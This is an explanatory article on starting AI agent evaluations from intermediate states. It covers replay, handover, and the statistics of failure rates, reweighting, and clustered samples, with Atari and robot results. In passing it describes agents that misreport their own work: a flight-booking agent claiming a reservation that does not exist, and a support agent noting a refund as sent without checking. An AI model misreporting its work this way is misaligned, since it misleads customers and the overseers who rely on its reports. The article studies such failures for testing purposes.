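# Starting AI Evaluations from Realistic Intermediate States

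## What does it mean to start an evaluation partway through a task?

An evaluation that starts partway through a task places an AI system in work already under way and scores what it does from there. The system inherits the task's history and an environment that earlier actions have changed. Most evaluations instead start from nearly the same clean state each time, such as a new conversation, a freshly installed computer or the first frame of a game.

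An evaluation can start partway through a task when it tests an agent, an AI system that acts over many steps, but not when it tests a chatbot that answers a single question. Agents built on language models usually act by calling software tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that agents change their environment and adapt to intermediate results, so mistakes can propagate and compound. Earlier steps therefore help create the situation the agent faces at each later step, and a tester could in principle start a test at any of them.

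Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. In the morning, an AI support agent confirms the customer's identity, approves a refund and writes in the case notes that the money has been sent. Its session then ends. In the afternoon, the customer writes again to ask where the money is, and a different model takes over the case. The payment ledger shows no refund, perhaps because the payment call failed after the agent wrote its note, or perhaps because the ledger updates slowly. If the model sends a new payment, it might be a duplicate, and if it tells the customer the money is on its way, that might be false. The model should check the payment's status before doing either, and ask a human if the status is still unclear. A test that starts with the customer's first complaint may never put a model in this situation.

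### The vocabulary

An episode is one complete run of a task, from its first state to its end. In the kettle case, it starts with the first complaint and ends when the ticket closes.

"State" needs more care, because it covers more than the conversation. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, a study of how training changes agents, write the state at step $t$ as

$$\Sigma_t = (T, x_t, h_t, b_t),$$

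where $T$ is the task, $x_t$ the condition of the environment, $h_t$ the history that the agent can see, and $b_t$ the number of actions it may still take. An intermediate state is any such bundle partway through an episode. In the afternoon the history $h_t$ contains the messages and notes, while the ledger belongs to $x_t$, and the model knows nothing of its contents until it runs a query. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, has the same split: the agent can read or change the shop's database only through tool calls. So a copy of the conversation is only a partial copy of the state.

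A trace, also called a "transcript" or "trajectory", is the recorded sequence of states, messages and actions from one run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines a trajectory as all the messages of a run joined in order, including both the model's output and the tools' replies. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In the kettle case, the transcript also differs from the state of the environment, but the mismatch arises in the middle of the episode and another model has to deal with it.

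The prefix is the part of a trace that the tester keeps fixed before the tested system takes over. Here that would be the morning's exchange plus the customer's new question. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents notice risks, writes the input at decision point $i$ as $(u, \tau_{<i})$, where $u$ is the user's instruction and $\tau_{<i}$ is every earlier step, each consisting of a thought, an action and an observation. The ordinary test is the special case $i = 1$, where the prefix is empty and the model has only the instruction to work from.

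When a tester runs many episodes, the start distribution is the set of probabilities with which they open in each possible state. A test split evenly between fresh complaints and interrupted refunds has a different start distribution from a test of fresh complaints alone, even if the agent and scoring are the same. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward, the probability of opening in state $s_0$ is usually written $d_0(s_0)$.

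A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action, and in practice it is usually a trained model. A state is on-policy if the tested system's own behaviour produced it, and off-policy if another system or a person did. The afternoon model faces an off-policy state because it did not handle the morning. If it had, the same notes and ledger would be on-policy.

A state is reachable if some sequence of possible events leads to it from a normal start. A state where an agent's notes list a payment that is missing from the ledger is reachable, since the payment can fail after the agent has written that it went through. A state with a refund dated earlier than its order is unreachable if the shop's software rejects such entries.

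A state is recoverable if some available course of action still leads to success. The kettle case is recoverable as long as somebody can find out what happened to the payment and make sure the customer receives it once. If the morning agent had sent the money to a stranger with no way of getting it back, the case might not be recoverable. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, call roughly this property "controllable". They count a state as controllable if it lies on a run that earned a high total reward, with a set number of steps still to play, which means someone has already succeeded from that state.

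A state can be reachable but not recoverable, or the reverse. A robot halfway through a fall is in a reachable state, but there may be no controller that can save it. A tester can easily write a case file that any competent agent would sort out, even though no real shop would produce it.

### Why most tests begin from a clean start

There is a good case for standard starts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and drew up a checklist for designers. Under two of its items, designers should clear all leftover data before each task and freeze the set-up when they release the benchmark. The checklist's cautionary example is KernelBench, a benchmark of writing code for graphics processors. Its designers failed to remove the correct answers from the processor's memory, so agents could get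 the right result by reading memory they weren't supposed to read.

Files and other state left over from an earlier task can distort scores even when they contain no answers. Agents create files, install packages and cache results as they work, and *AlphaDiana* (2026), a measurement system for agents, warns that if these survive into the next task, the score depends on the order in which the tasks ran. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers wipe and refill the environment for every trial, and *STAGE-Claw* (2026) accepts a task into its benchmark only if the initial state is identical on every run. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) cites a review by Zhu and colleagues, who report that τ-bench reinitialises its database between runs.

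Identical openings also make comparison easier, because if two models begin from the same state, the start can't explain a difference in their scores. Clean starts take little work to set up, since one prepared machine and one prompt will do for every model. Starting partway through a task can take much more. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted 75 coding tasks at a total of 181 points and tried four ways of briefing the successor at each point, which came to 724 runs for every model tested.

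The starting state that trials share can include earlier work. A tester can save the kettle case as it stood in the afternoon and restore exactly that state before every trial, and the test will be as repeatable as one that starts from a blank screen. *AlphaDiana* lists restoring a snapshot of the file system as one way to carry out a reset. Repeatability rules out leakage from one trial to the next, but not history that the tester included on purpose.

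A clean start leaves out much of how people ordinarily work. KC and Budathoki observe that coding benchmarks test whether one uninterrupted agent can resolve an issue, whereas in real software work people and agents interrupt tasks, reassign them and resume them from whatever state the last one left. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, note that companies also switch models partway through a conversation, because of an upgrade, a routing rule or a fallback when one provider fails, while most evaluations assume a single model throughout. The new model then has to work from a long history it did not write, in which the previous model may have made mistakes and the user may have already settled some questions.

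In robotics, Lan and colleagues similarly object that testers often start agents from one fixed point with very small random variations, so an agent that has learned only a narrow set of movements can pass even if it can't keep its balance in general.

### Three ways to begin in the middle

The lightest method keeps a conversation and regenerates the reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, do this at OpenAI under the name deployment simulation. They sample user messages uniformly from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, keep everything up to and including the sampled message, delete the rest, and have a model that OpenAI has not yet released write the next response. Because the sampling is uniform, the start distribution resembles everyday traffic and not a collection of hard cases. (It is traffic from users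 who allow such use of their data, with several kinds of conversation filtered out.)

In the kettle case, the tester would keep the exchange through the customer's afternoon question and read the new model's answer. This restores the text of the conversation but little else, so if the model decides to look up the payment, the tester also needs a ledger in the condition it had that afternoon. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes this as a challenge for any tool that depends on changing outside resources, such as web pages or local files. Williams and colleagues also stop after one response, so the customer never reacts to it. They call this an approximation, though in early experiments they saw no meaningful gain from simulating further turns.

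A tester can also restore the environment itself, either by loading a saved copy or by restarting the task and repeating the recorded actions. Liu and Qian use the second method in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. They reset the task with the same random seed, replay the earlier actions, and require the observation, the list of permitted actions and the prompt to match the recording. Two different agents then continue from identical copies, with the same history and the same number of actions left. In the refund example, the tester would rebuild the notes, the ledger and the payment system, let the model act, and count the payments that left the account.

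In a handover, one agent begins the task and another must finish it. KC and Budathoki interrupt a coding agent at predefined points, such as just after its first edit to the source code, and give the code as it stands to a successor. They vary how much the successor learns about the earlier work, from the files alone to the full log, so the test measures the briefing as well as the model. In Lan and colleagues' tests with simulated robots, one agent controls the body for a while and another takes over mid-movement. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, call the general problem "task takeover" and ask whether the receiving model respects what its predecessor settled. In one of their set-ups, the earlier agent has already changed the address on an order, and the receiver should report this without changing the address again.

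The published example closest to the kettle case comes from *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). A user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model picks an invoice, the user confirms the choice, and the payment succeeds. A second model then takes over before the receipt has been sent. It cannot start again, because that would charge the user twice, and it cannot switch to another invoice, because the user's confirmation was binding even before the payment. It also cannot report success while the receipt is unsent. *Do Not Restart* describes this situation as "fixed progress plus unfinished work". A valid continuation, by the paper's definition, must be executable from the state actually reached, preserve accepted choices and completed effects, and fulfill every remaining obligation.

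Deng and colleagues assume trustworthy receipts for whatever has already happened, so the successor can tell what can't be undone. The kettle refund is harder than the invoice in this respect because its records disagree, and the successor must first work out which steps are final.

Experiments mix these methods. Liu and Qian restore an environment and also hand the run to a different agent. In Williams and colleagues' replays, an older model wrote the earlier assistant turns, which makes the prefixes off-policy. When interpreting a result, it helps to check whether the starting state included the environment as well as the conversation, and what produced each.

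### Why a longer task is not the same thing

A tester could instead give the agent a longer task and wait for it to get into difficulties. The advantage over the methods above is that every state in the run is reachable, because the agent has just reached it. But the tester does not choose which states come up, which Liu and Qian call the endogenous state problem. In their illustration, two agents receive the same household task, and one ends up at the wrong cabinet with raw beef while the other has already cooked the beef and put it on the table. Their final scores combine two abilities, getting into a good position and finishing from one.

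Suppose a model always checks that a refund has gone through before it writes a note saying so. If it handled a case from the start, it would probably never record a refund that wasn't in the ledger, however long the task. But it could inherit a case with that error from a less careful predecessor, and a longer test from a clean start would not show what it does then.

### What the evidence has to settle

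Mid-task starts are more trouble than standard ones, so they are worth using only if they find failures that standard starts miss and that could happen in use.

A high failure rate doesn't by itself show that the intermediate start made the difference or that the failures are relevant to real use. To show the first, testers have to run the same system from a standard start too, and they need some assurance that success was still possible from the intermediate state, since any system would fail if it wasn't. Relevance to real use is harder to establish. Almost any agent will fail if the tester writes a contradictory enough case file, but the failure has little bearing on customers if the shop's software could never leave its records in that condition, or if the model behaves differently because it recognises the file as a fabrication.

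Taking the starting points from real traffic does much to make an evaluation relevant, but it makes rare failures hard to find. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a run of a million samples is unlikely to contain.

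## What does a failure rate measured from such a start tell us?

Suppose a tester restarts a model 200 times from the afternoon of the kettle case and counts 60 failures. The 30% failure rate measures how often the model fails once it is in that position. It doesn't measure how often the model gets there, and what customers experience depends on both.

### One quantity, three averages

Let $f(s)$ be the probability that the tested system fails when it takes over in state $s$. The tester must decide in advance what counts as a failure and how long to watch for one. In the kettle case, a failure could be any episode that ends with the customer being paid twice or not at all. Williams and colleagues grade only the next reply, so their $f(s)$ is the probability that that reply is bad.

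Every test estimates an average of $f$ over some set of states, and the averages differ in how they weight those states:

$$
F_{\text{standard}} = \sum_s d_0(s)\,f(s), \qquad
F_{\text{mid-task}} = \sum_s \mu(s)\,f(s), \qquad
F_{\text{deployment}} = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,f(s).
$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of standard starts, $\mu$ is the distribution of starts the tester chose, and $d_\pi$ describes how often the system, following its policy $\pi$, will meet each state in real use. If failure applies to a whole episode, $d_\pi$ should count one state per episode, such as the state when the customer writes back. Otherwise an episode that ends badly would count once for every state it passed through.

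Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use the same two averages to study how agents learn. They measure a policy's expected reward from the usual starts and from a "restart distribution" that the designer chooses. They point out that the average over the usual starts barely changes when the policy improves in states it seldom reaches, even if the agent needs that improvement to perform well.

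In a standard test, the system passes through intermediate states on its way to the end, so the $f$ of a standard start already includes whatever happens in those states, weighted by how often the system itself reaches each one. If the standard starts resemble real openings and the test environment behaves like the real one, the standard average equals the deployment average. However, learning anything about a rare state this way takes a great many episodes.

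### The refund example in numbers

Suppose that in 1% of the shop's refund episodes, the customer writes back when the notes record a payment that isn't in the ledger. Suppose also that the model fails 30% of the time from that state and 0.1% of the time in all other episodes.

| State when the customer writes back | Share of episodes | Failure rate from there | Contribution to the overall rate |
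|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and ledger disagree | 1% | 30% | 0.300% |
| Anything else | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
| All episodes | 100% | | 0.399% |

The awkward state causes about three quarters of all failures, but a tester who runs 200 standard episodes will see it only twice on average. The chance of seeing no failure from it in those episodes is $(1 - 0.01 \times 0.3)^{200}$, or about 55%. The chance of seeing no failure of any kind is 45%.

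If the tester instead starts 200 episodes in the awkward state, about 60 of them will fail. The measured rate has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points either way, based on the standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/200}$. Getting 60 such failures from the standard start would take around 20,000 episodes. The restarts also make improvements easier to detect. If a fix halves the failure rate from the awkward state, the tester sees about 30 failures instead of 60, but the overall rate only drops from 0.399% to 0.249%, a change that 200 standard episodes could not detect.

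### Why 30% is not the deployment rate

To convert the 30% into a rate in use, the tester has to multiply it by how often the model reaches the state, which can differ between models. Suppose payments fail silently in 2% of refunds and the current model records success without checking in half of those cases, so it reaches the state in 1% of episodes. A new model that makes this mistake in only one in twenty of those cases reaches the state in 0.1% of episodes. If it recovers no more often than the current model, the restart test still gives 30%, but the state's contribution to the overall failure rate falls from 0.3% to 0.03%, and the overall rate falls to about 0.13%.

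Splitting the frequency this way also shows which part might carry over to a new model. The tester can find how often payments fail silently from the shop's payment logs, and that rate has little to do with which model handles the case. The tester has to measure again how often the model fails to notice, because that depends on the model.

The gap between the two kinds of rate can be much larger than in the refund example. Besides its uniform samples of traffic, OpenAI has an evaluation called Challenging Prompts, made of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time on these prompts. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the rate was 13.7 per 100,000 replies, about 1,200 times lower. For harassment, the figures were 21.0% and 63.4 per 100,000, a factor of about 330, so one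 rate can't be converted to the other with a fixed multiplier.

Hard starts can also miss failures that occur in ordinary traffic. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but it gave 11.4 per 100,000 in production.

### Reweighting starts taken from an older system

Before release there are no real traces of the new system, so testers often cut their starts from an older system's traces. These contain each state as often as the old system met it. If the tester knows both frequencies, a correction is possible:

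$$
\sum_s d_{\text{new}}(s)\,f(s) \;=\; \sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\,\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\,f(s).
$$

In practice, this means running the new system from the old states and multiplying each failure by how often the new system visits its starting state, divided by how often the old system does. In the refund example, failures from the awkward state get a weight of $0.1\%/1\% = 0.1$ and all others get about 1.01, which gives the correct failure rate of 0.13%.

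The ratio comes from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018). The paper estimates a new policy's reward purely from old records, so its formula also includes a factor for how likely each system is to take the recorded action. A restart test can drop that factor because the new system itself acts from the restored state.

The same correction works for starts that the tester picked by hand, with $\mu$ in place of $d_{\text{old}}$, but the resulting estimate can be very noisy. Suppose the tester runs the new model 200 times from the awkward state and 200 times from ordinary ones. A failure from the awkward state has a weight of 0.002, and an ordinary failure has a weight of almost 2. The true failure rate is 0.13%, but the ordinary starts will most likely produce no failures, which gives an estimate of 0.03%. A single ordinary failure would raise the estimate to 0.53%.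 *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that estimates from reweighted replies have a large variance when a few failures carry most of the weight.

#### States the old system never visited

Reweighting fails for a state that is missing from the old traces, because there is no start from that state to reweight and the weight would have zero in its denominator. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the old policy visits every state with positive probability. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) defines a measure of the mismatch between two state distributions, which is finite only if the sampling distribution covers every state in the target.

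A new model can easily violate this. Suppose the shop lets its new model issue store credit, which the old one could not do. Some customers will now come back with credit that the model only half set up. If that happens in 2% of episodes and the model fails in a fifth of them, these cases add 0.4 percentage points to the failure rate, more than everything else in the example combined. The old traces contain no such cases, so the reweighted estimate omits them, and the tester could not tell from the data that anything was missing. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method. They propose oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, but say that even this would not be enough if a new capability creates risks that old prefixes don't bring out.

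A state that the old system visited very rarely is nearly as bad. Suppose the old system reached it once in 10,000 episodes and the new system reaches it once in 100. Each start from that state then has a weight of 100, and a collection of 10,000 old traces contains only about one such start. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare failures by sampling from a deliberately altered model, calls the equivalent problem "under-coverage" and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the altered model fails more often.

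#### Why language models rarely come with weights

The method is easiest to apply when the tester controls the target distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generates test questions from adjustable parameters, concentrates on the regions where models tend to fail, and then reweights the results to estimate the true error rate. It can do this because it defines the original distribution itself. It also mixes in some draws from that distribution, which keeps the weights bounded.

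A tester with a pile of conversations has nothing so convenient. Counting how often each model visits a state doesn't work, because the state includes the whole history and nearly every long conversation is unique. One could try to calculate the ratio instead. If customers and tools react in the same way to the same history, their probabilities cancel, and only the assistant's own actions $a_k$, each taken after history $h_k$, remain:

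$$
\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s_t)}{d_{\text{old}}(s_t)} \;=\; \prod_{k<t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid h_k)}.
$$

Liu and colleagues show that the variance of a product like this can grow exponentially with its length. If the new model is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 recorded steps, the weight is about 117, and if it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.005. A few conversations with large weights would then determine the estimate.

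Their solution is to weight by state and ignore the path that led there. In their example, states are arranged in a circle, and one policy mostly moves clockwise while the other mostly moves counterclockwise. The paths are very different, but both policies visit every state equally often, so every state has a weight of one. Weighting by state doesn't help with conversations, because the state includes the whole path and two different histories never merge into the same state.

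The calculation is also hard to do in practice because it needs the probability that each model would have written the recorded text, which outside testers often can't obtain. If a model reasons privately before it replies, the probability of the visible reply is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it. When the traces come from several older models, there is also no single old policy whose probability can be the divisor. *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) raises this difficulty for methods of this kind.

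The tester can get around some of this by sorting histories into types, such as "the notes record a payment that the ledger lacks", and comparing how often each model reaches each type. This assumes that the new model fails about equally often from all histories of a type, whichever model wrote them. It also means running the new model from standard starts to count its visits, and at 0.1% that takes 1,000 episodes for a single expected visit. (Staged methods, such as the one that Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, describe, avoid old traces altogether by restarting from promising prefixes that the tested model has just written.)

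### Drawing by turn and drawing by conversation

Even with suitable traces, how a tester picks starting points from them can change the measured failure rate. Suppose nine support conversations have two turns each and a tenth has 42. The model gives a bad reply 1% of the time in the short conversations and 10% of the time in the long one.

A tester who draws uniformly from all 60 turns will land in the long conversation 70% of the time and measure a failure rate of 7.3%. If the tester first draws a conversation and then a turn within it, the long one comes up only 10% of the time and the rate is 1.9%. Both rates are correct, but the 7.3% is the share of all replies that are bad, while the 1.9% weights every conversation equally. If the shop wants to know what share of conversations contain at least one bad reply, the answer is about 12% if failures are independent.

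Medical statisticians face the same choice when they randomise whole hospitals or schools. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of guidelines for such trials, gives an example in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in two groups of 10 people each and an effect of 1 in two groups of 100 each. The average effect is 1.4 if every person counts equally and 3 if every group does. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* explains that the two averages can differ when group size is associated with the outcome. In support conversations, length is plausibly associated with the outcome, since a conversation often gets long because something has gone wrong.

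Williams and colleagues draw user turns uniformly and report rates per 100,000 replies, so long conversations count for more in their figures. This is consistent with their production measurements, which use the same unit. Comparing a rate per turn with a rate per conversation would be an error. A tester who has drawn by turn can recover the equal-conversation average by weighting each result by one over the length of its conversation.

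### Many starts from one trace

A long trace offers many possible starting points, but their results can be correlated. If the model wrote a false note at turn 7, starts at turns 8, 9 and 10 all inherit it. The new model will probably handle all three well or all three badly, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, quotes a formula from survey sampling for how much this matters. If each trace supplies $n$ starts and the outcomes within a trace have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent starts by a factor of

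$$
1 + \rho\,(n - 1).
$$

Suppose the 200 restarts in the refund example were 20 starts from each of ten traces, with a correlation of 0.5. The factor is 10.5, so the 200 starts give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The margin around the 30% grows from six percentage points to about 21, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 51%.

The effect is similar in ordinary benchmarks that ask several questions about one text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for this grouping. The correct standard error, which allows for it, was about three times the naive one on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the problem depends on how alike the grouped items are, so a tester has to check how large it is.

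Repeating the same start many times has a related limit. Miller splits a score's variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers, and repetition reduces only the second. In his example, where scores are right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice removes a third of the variance, but no number of repetitions removes more than two thirds. Two hundred restarts from a single saved refund case give a good estimate of $f$ for that case but little information about other cases where the notes and the ledger disagree.

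The standard remedy is to treat the trace as the unit of analysis. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups rather than individual results. This works less well with only a few traces. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups, below which the usual correction tends to understate the error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that standard confidence intervals fail for small evaluations with grouped questions. On a fixed budget, a tester studying a type of situation should generally choose more traces over more starts per trace.

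### Which claims each average supports

One failure from one reachable state is enough to show that a failure exists, so a tester making that claim doesn't need a distribution of starting states. Restarting from awkward states is an efficient way to find such a failure, and even ten heavily correlated traces are fine. The claim fails only if the state could not have occurred.

Comparing two systems requires more care, but the tester still doesn't need to know how often each state comes up. Both systems should start from the same states, and the tester should look at the difference on each one. Miller shows that this pairing reduces noise whenever the systems tend to do badly on the same items. In an example where the answers have no randomness and the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. The choice of starting states can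 still favour one system. If the tester collected them from runs in which one system failed, the test targets that system's weaknesses.

The comparison also holds only for the starts in the test. A rival model might fail 10% of the time from the awkward refund state and 0.5% of the time elsewhere. It would fail a third as often as the original model in the restart test, but if both models reach the awkward state in 1% of episodes, its overall failure rate would be higher, at 0.595% compared with the original's 0.399%. Kakade and Langford make the same point about training. A perfect policy is best under every start distribution, but the imperfect policy that does best under the restart distribution may do poorly from the usual starts. Something like this happened between GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.1. For violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe replies to the challenging prompts rose from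 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

Forecasting a failure rate requires starts that occur as often in the test as they will in use, or weights that correct for the difference. Uniform sampling from recent traffic comes close, but the older model wrote the earlier replies, so the result is the new model's $f$ averaged over the old model's states. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution", although they found that flaws in rebuilding the environment contributed more to their largest errors than this shift did. With hand-picked starts, uncertainty about how often the state occurs makes the forecast uncertain too. If the shop knows only that its new model will reach the awkward state in between 0.1% and 1% of episodes, then the state will add between 0.03% and 0.3% to the failure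 rate, and more restarts will not narrow that range.

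## Do game-playing and simulated-robot agents fail from states that others reach?

They often do. In some environments they fail most of the time, while in others the effect is small. In the main experiments, which date from 2015 to 2023, each agent learned to play one game or control one simulated body by reinforcement learning. These agents are far simpler than today's systems but easier to test, because a simulator can restore an intermediate state exactly.

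### Atari agents in the middle of a human's game

In the mid-2010s, researchers at Google DeepMind trained agents to play Atari 2600 video games from screen pixels. Their standard agent was the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The emulator that ran the games had no randomness, so the same button presses from the same start always gave the same result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the concern that an agent might therefore score well by remembering a sequence of actions "without much need to generalize".

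As a precaution, testers already had the agent do nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30, before it took control. These "no-op starts" vary the timing a little, but the agent still begins at the opening of the game. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) added a harder test called human starts. In each of 49 games, the agent started from 100 points chosen at random from a professional player's games. Play stopped at the end of the game or after 30 minutes, including the human's part, and only the agent's own points counted.

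Both papers put the results for different games on a common scale:

$$
\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.
$$

An agent that presses buttons at random gets 0%, and one that matches the human professional gets 100%. Van Hasselt and colleagues give these medians over the 49 games:

| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% |
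| Gorila | 96% | 78% |
| Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% |

Gorila, Nair and colleagues' system, trains a DQN with 100 copies playing in parallel. Double DQN corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of its actions. A more carefully tuned version of Double DQN reached 116.7% from human starts. DQN and Gorila look about equal from no-op starts, but Gorila leads by 30 percentage points from human starts. Nair and colleagues suggest that Gorila's parallel players gave it experience of many more states.

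The two columns are not directly comparable, because no-op games stopped after five minutes and human-start games after 30. A strong human can gain more from the extra time than a weak agent. In Asteroids, for example, the human benchmark rose from 13,157 points to 36,517. Some individual games give clearer evidence of failure. In Asterix, DQN scored 6,012 points in up to five minutes from no-op starts but only 125 in the longer games from human starts, where random play scored 165. Nair and colleagues list six games in which DQN did worse than random play. In Pong, however, DQN's score fell only from 18.9 to 16.2.

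### Editing a single game

A position from a human's game differs from the agent's usual positions in many ways, so a low score doesn't show which difference caused it. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an editable copy of the Atari game Amidar so that they could change one thing at a time. In Amidar, the player walks around a grid of lines, earns points for crossing each line segment for the first time, and dies if it touches one of five enemies.

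Witty and colleagues divide the game's states into on-policy, off-policy and unreachable. Their "off-policy" category is a little narrower than "states produced by someone other than the agent", because a position from a human's game is still on-policy if the agent would have reached it anyway.

In their terms, an agent generalises to a state if it judges its prospects accurately and plays nearly as well as possible from there:

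$$
|\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta.
$$

Here $\hat{v}(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the reward to come, $v_\pi(s)$ is the reward its policy earns on average, $v^*(s)$ is the best any policy could earn, and $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small tolerances.

The off-policy states came from three sources. Some came from games that four people had played. For others, called "agent swaps", a different trained agent played the first 100 to 900 steps. For the rest, the tested agent played normally and then took 10 or 20 random actions. The unreachable states came from editing the board before play began, by removing enemies, shifting one enemy along its path, adding a line, filling in one to four lines, or moving the player. For example, a new game of the original Amidar can never open with a line already filled.

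The DQN agent did worst when lines were already filled or the player started in a different place. It mostly stood still, and many games ended before it had crossed a single line. In one example, filling one line cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this left it at least as close to finishing the level. The agent also overestimated its future reward from the off-policy and unreachable states, whereas in normal games its errors were small and centred on zero.

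Agents could score well from these positions if they were trained for them. Agents that Witty and colleagues trained specifically for filled lines earned 77% of the baseline reward, and those trained for random player positions earned 90%. When enemies were removed, however, even a specially trained agent earned only 14%, so a low score in that condition is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

More varied training helped the most. When an agent took 50 random actions at the start of every training game, its reward nearly doubled in games with human starts and in all the edited conditions. Training for longer raised the score in normal games but slightly reduced it in the others.

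All of this evidence comes from one game and one family of agents. Failures from unreachable states don't directly affect anyone playing the real Amidar, though they do show how narrow the agent's skill was. Failures from reachable and unreachable states may still be connected. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that practice over more of the reachable states should also help with unreachable ones, because an agent with narrow experience can come to rely on coincidences, such as a background colour that happened to appear with the right move.

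### Simulated robots in a relay race

Lan and colleagues ran a much larger experiment similar to agent swaps, using simulated robots instead of games. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four bodies. The bodies were Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), Ant (four legs) and Humanoid (the hardest to balance). Three of the algorithms, SAC, TD3 and PPO, are commonly used to train such agents. The fourth was a variant of PPO designed to withstand small errors in what the agent observes.

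Every agent took a turn as the "stranger" that supplies the states. Each stranger produced 200 runs, from which Lan and colleagues kept the 100 with the highest reward and drew five states from each. The test agent took over in each of these 500 states and had to continue for 500 steps without falling. A full run lasts 1,000 steps, so the handover came in the first half.

To show that the states were recoverable, they also measured how often the stranger itself fell when it continued from them. In Humanoid, this "reference failure rate" was 3.91% for PPO agents and 0.92% for SAC agents. The SAC rate is close to the 0.62% that SAC agents recorded from the normal start. PPO agents failed 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents that differed only in their random training seed, and SAC agents failed 38.0% of the time when they took over from other SAC agents.

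The table gives the reference rate for each algorithm, followed by the failure rate when its agents took over from one another.

| Body | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92% → 38.0% | 0.62% → 60.5% | 3.91% → 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.78% → 26.9% | 0.31% → 36.9% | 0.00% → 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.37% → 32.6% | 0.53% → 19.8% | 0.85% → 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.63% → 2.70% | 1.11% → 10.0% | 1.03% → 3.52% |

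A competent agent can therefore fail from a state that another competent agent almost always handles, and ordinary testing doesn't reveal this. But the effect varies greatly by environment. PPO agents failed at about 20 times the reference rate in Humanoid and only about three times the reference rate in Ant. Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to Ant's four legs, which make it hard to fall over.

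The table is less reliable as a ranking of algorithms, because the PPO agents trained for one million steps and the others for three million. Agents sometimes failed much more often from states reached by agents trained with a different algorithm. For example, TD3 agents failed from 96.2% of the Humanoid states reached by agents trained with the observation-robust variant of PPO. That variant's agents failed from 77.0% of even one another's states, so resistance to small observation errors did not carry over to unfamiliar positions.

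Lan and colleagues checked whether the simulator's criterion for a fall was too strict. They let the simulation continue after a fall and counted a failure only if the agent earned less than 500 reward, where about 2,800 is normal. SAC agents still failed from 30.6% of the Humanoid states that other SAC agents had reached.

### Why a good position for one agent is bad for another

Lan and colleagues' explanation is that each agent learns to control the body only in the states that it usually visits, and that different agents visit different states. They took the best two Humanoid agents from each of three algorithms and plotted 5,000 states from each agent on a two-dimensional map. The six sets barely overlapped, even when two agents shared an algorithm. (The map comes from t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points together but distorts larger distances, so it is better evidence that the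 states differ than of how much they differ.)

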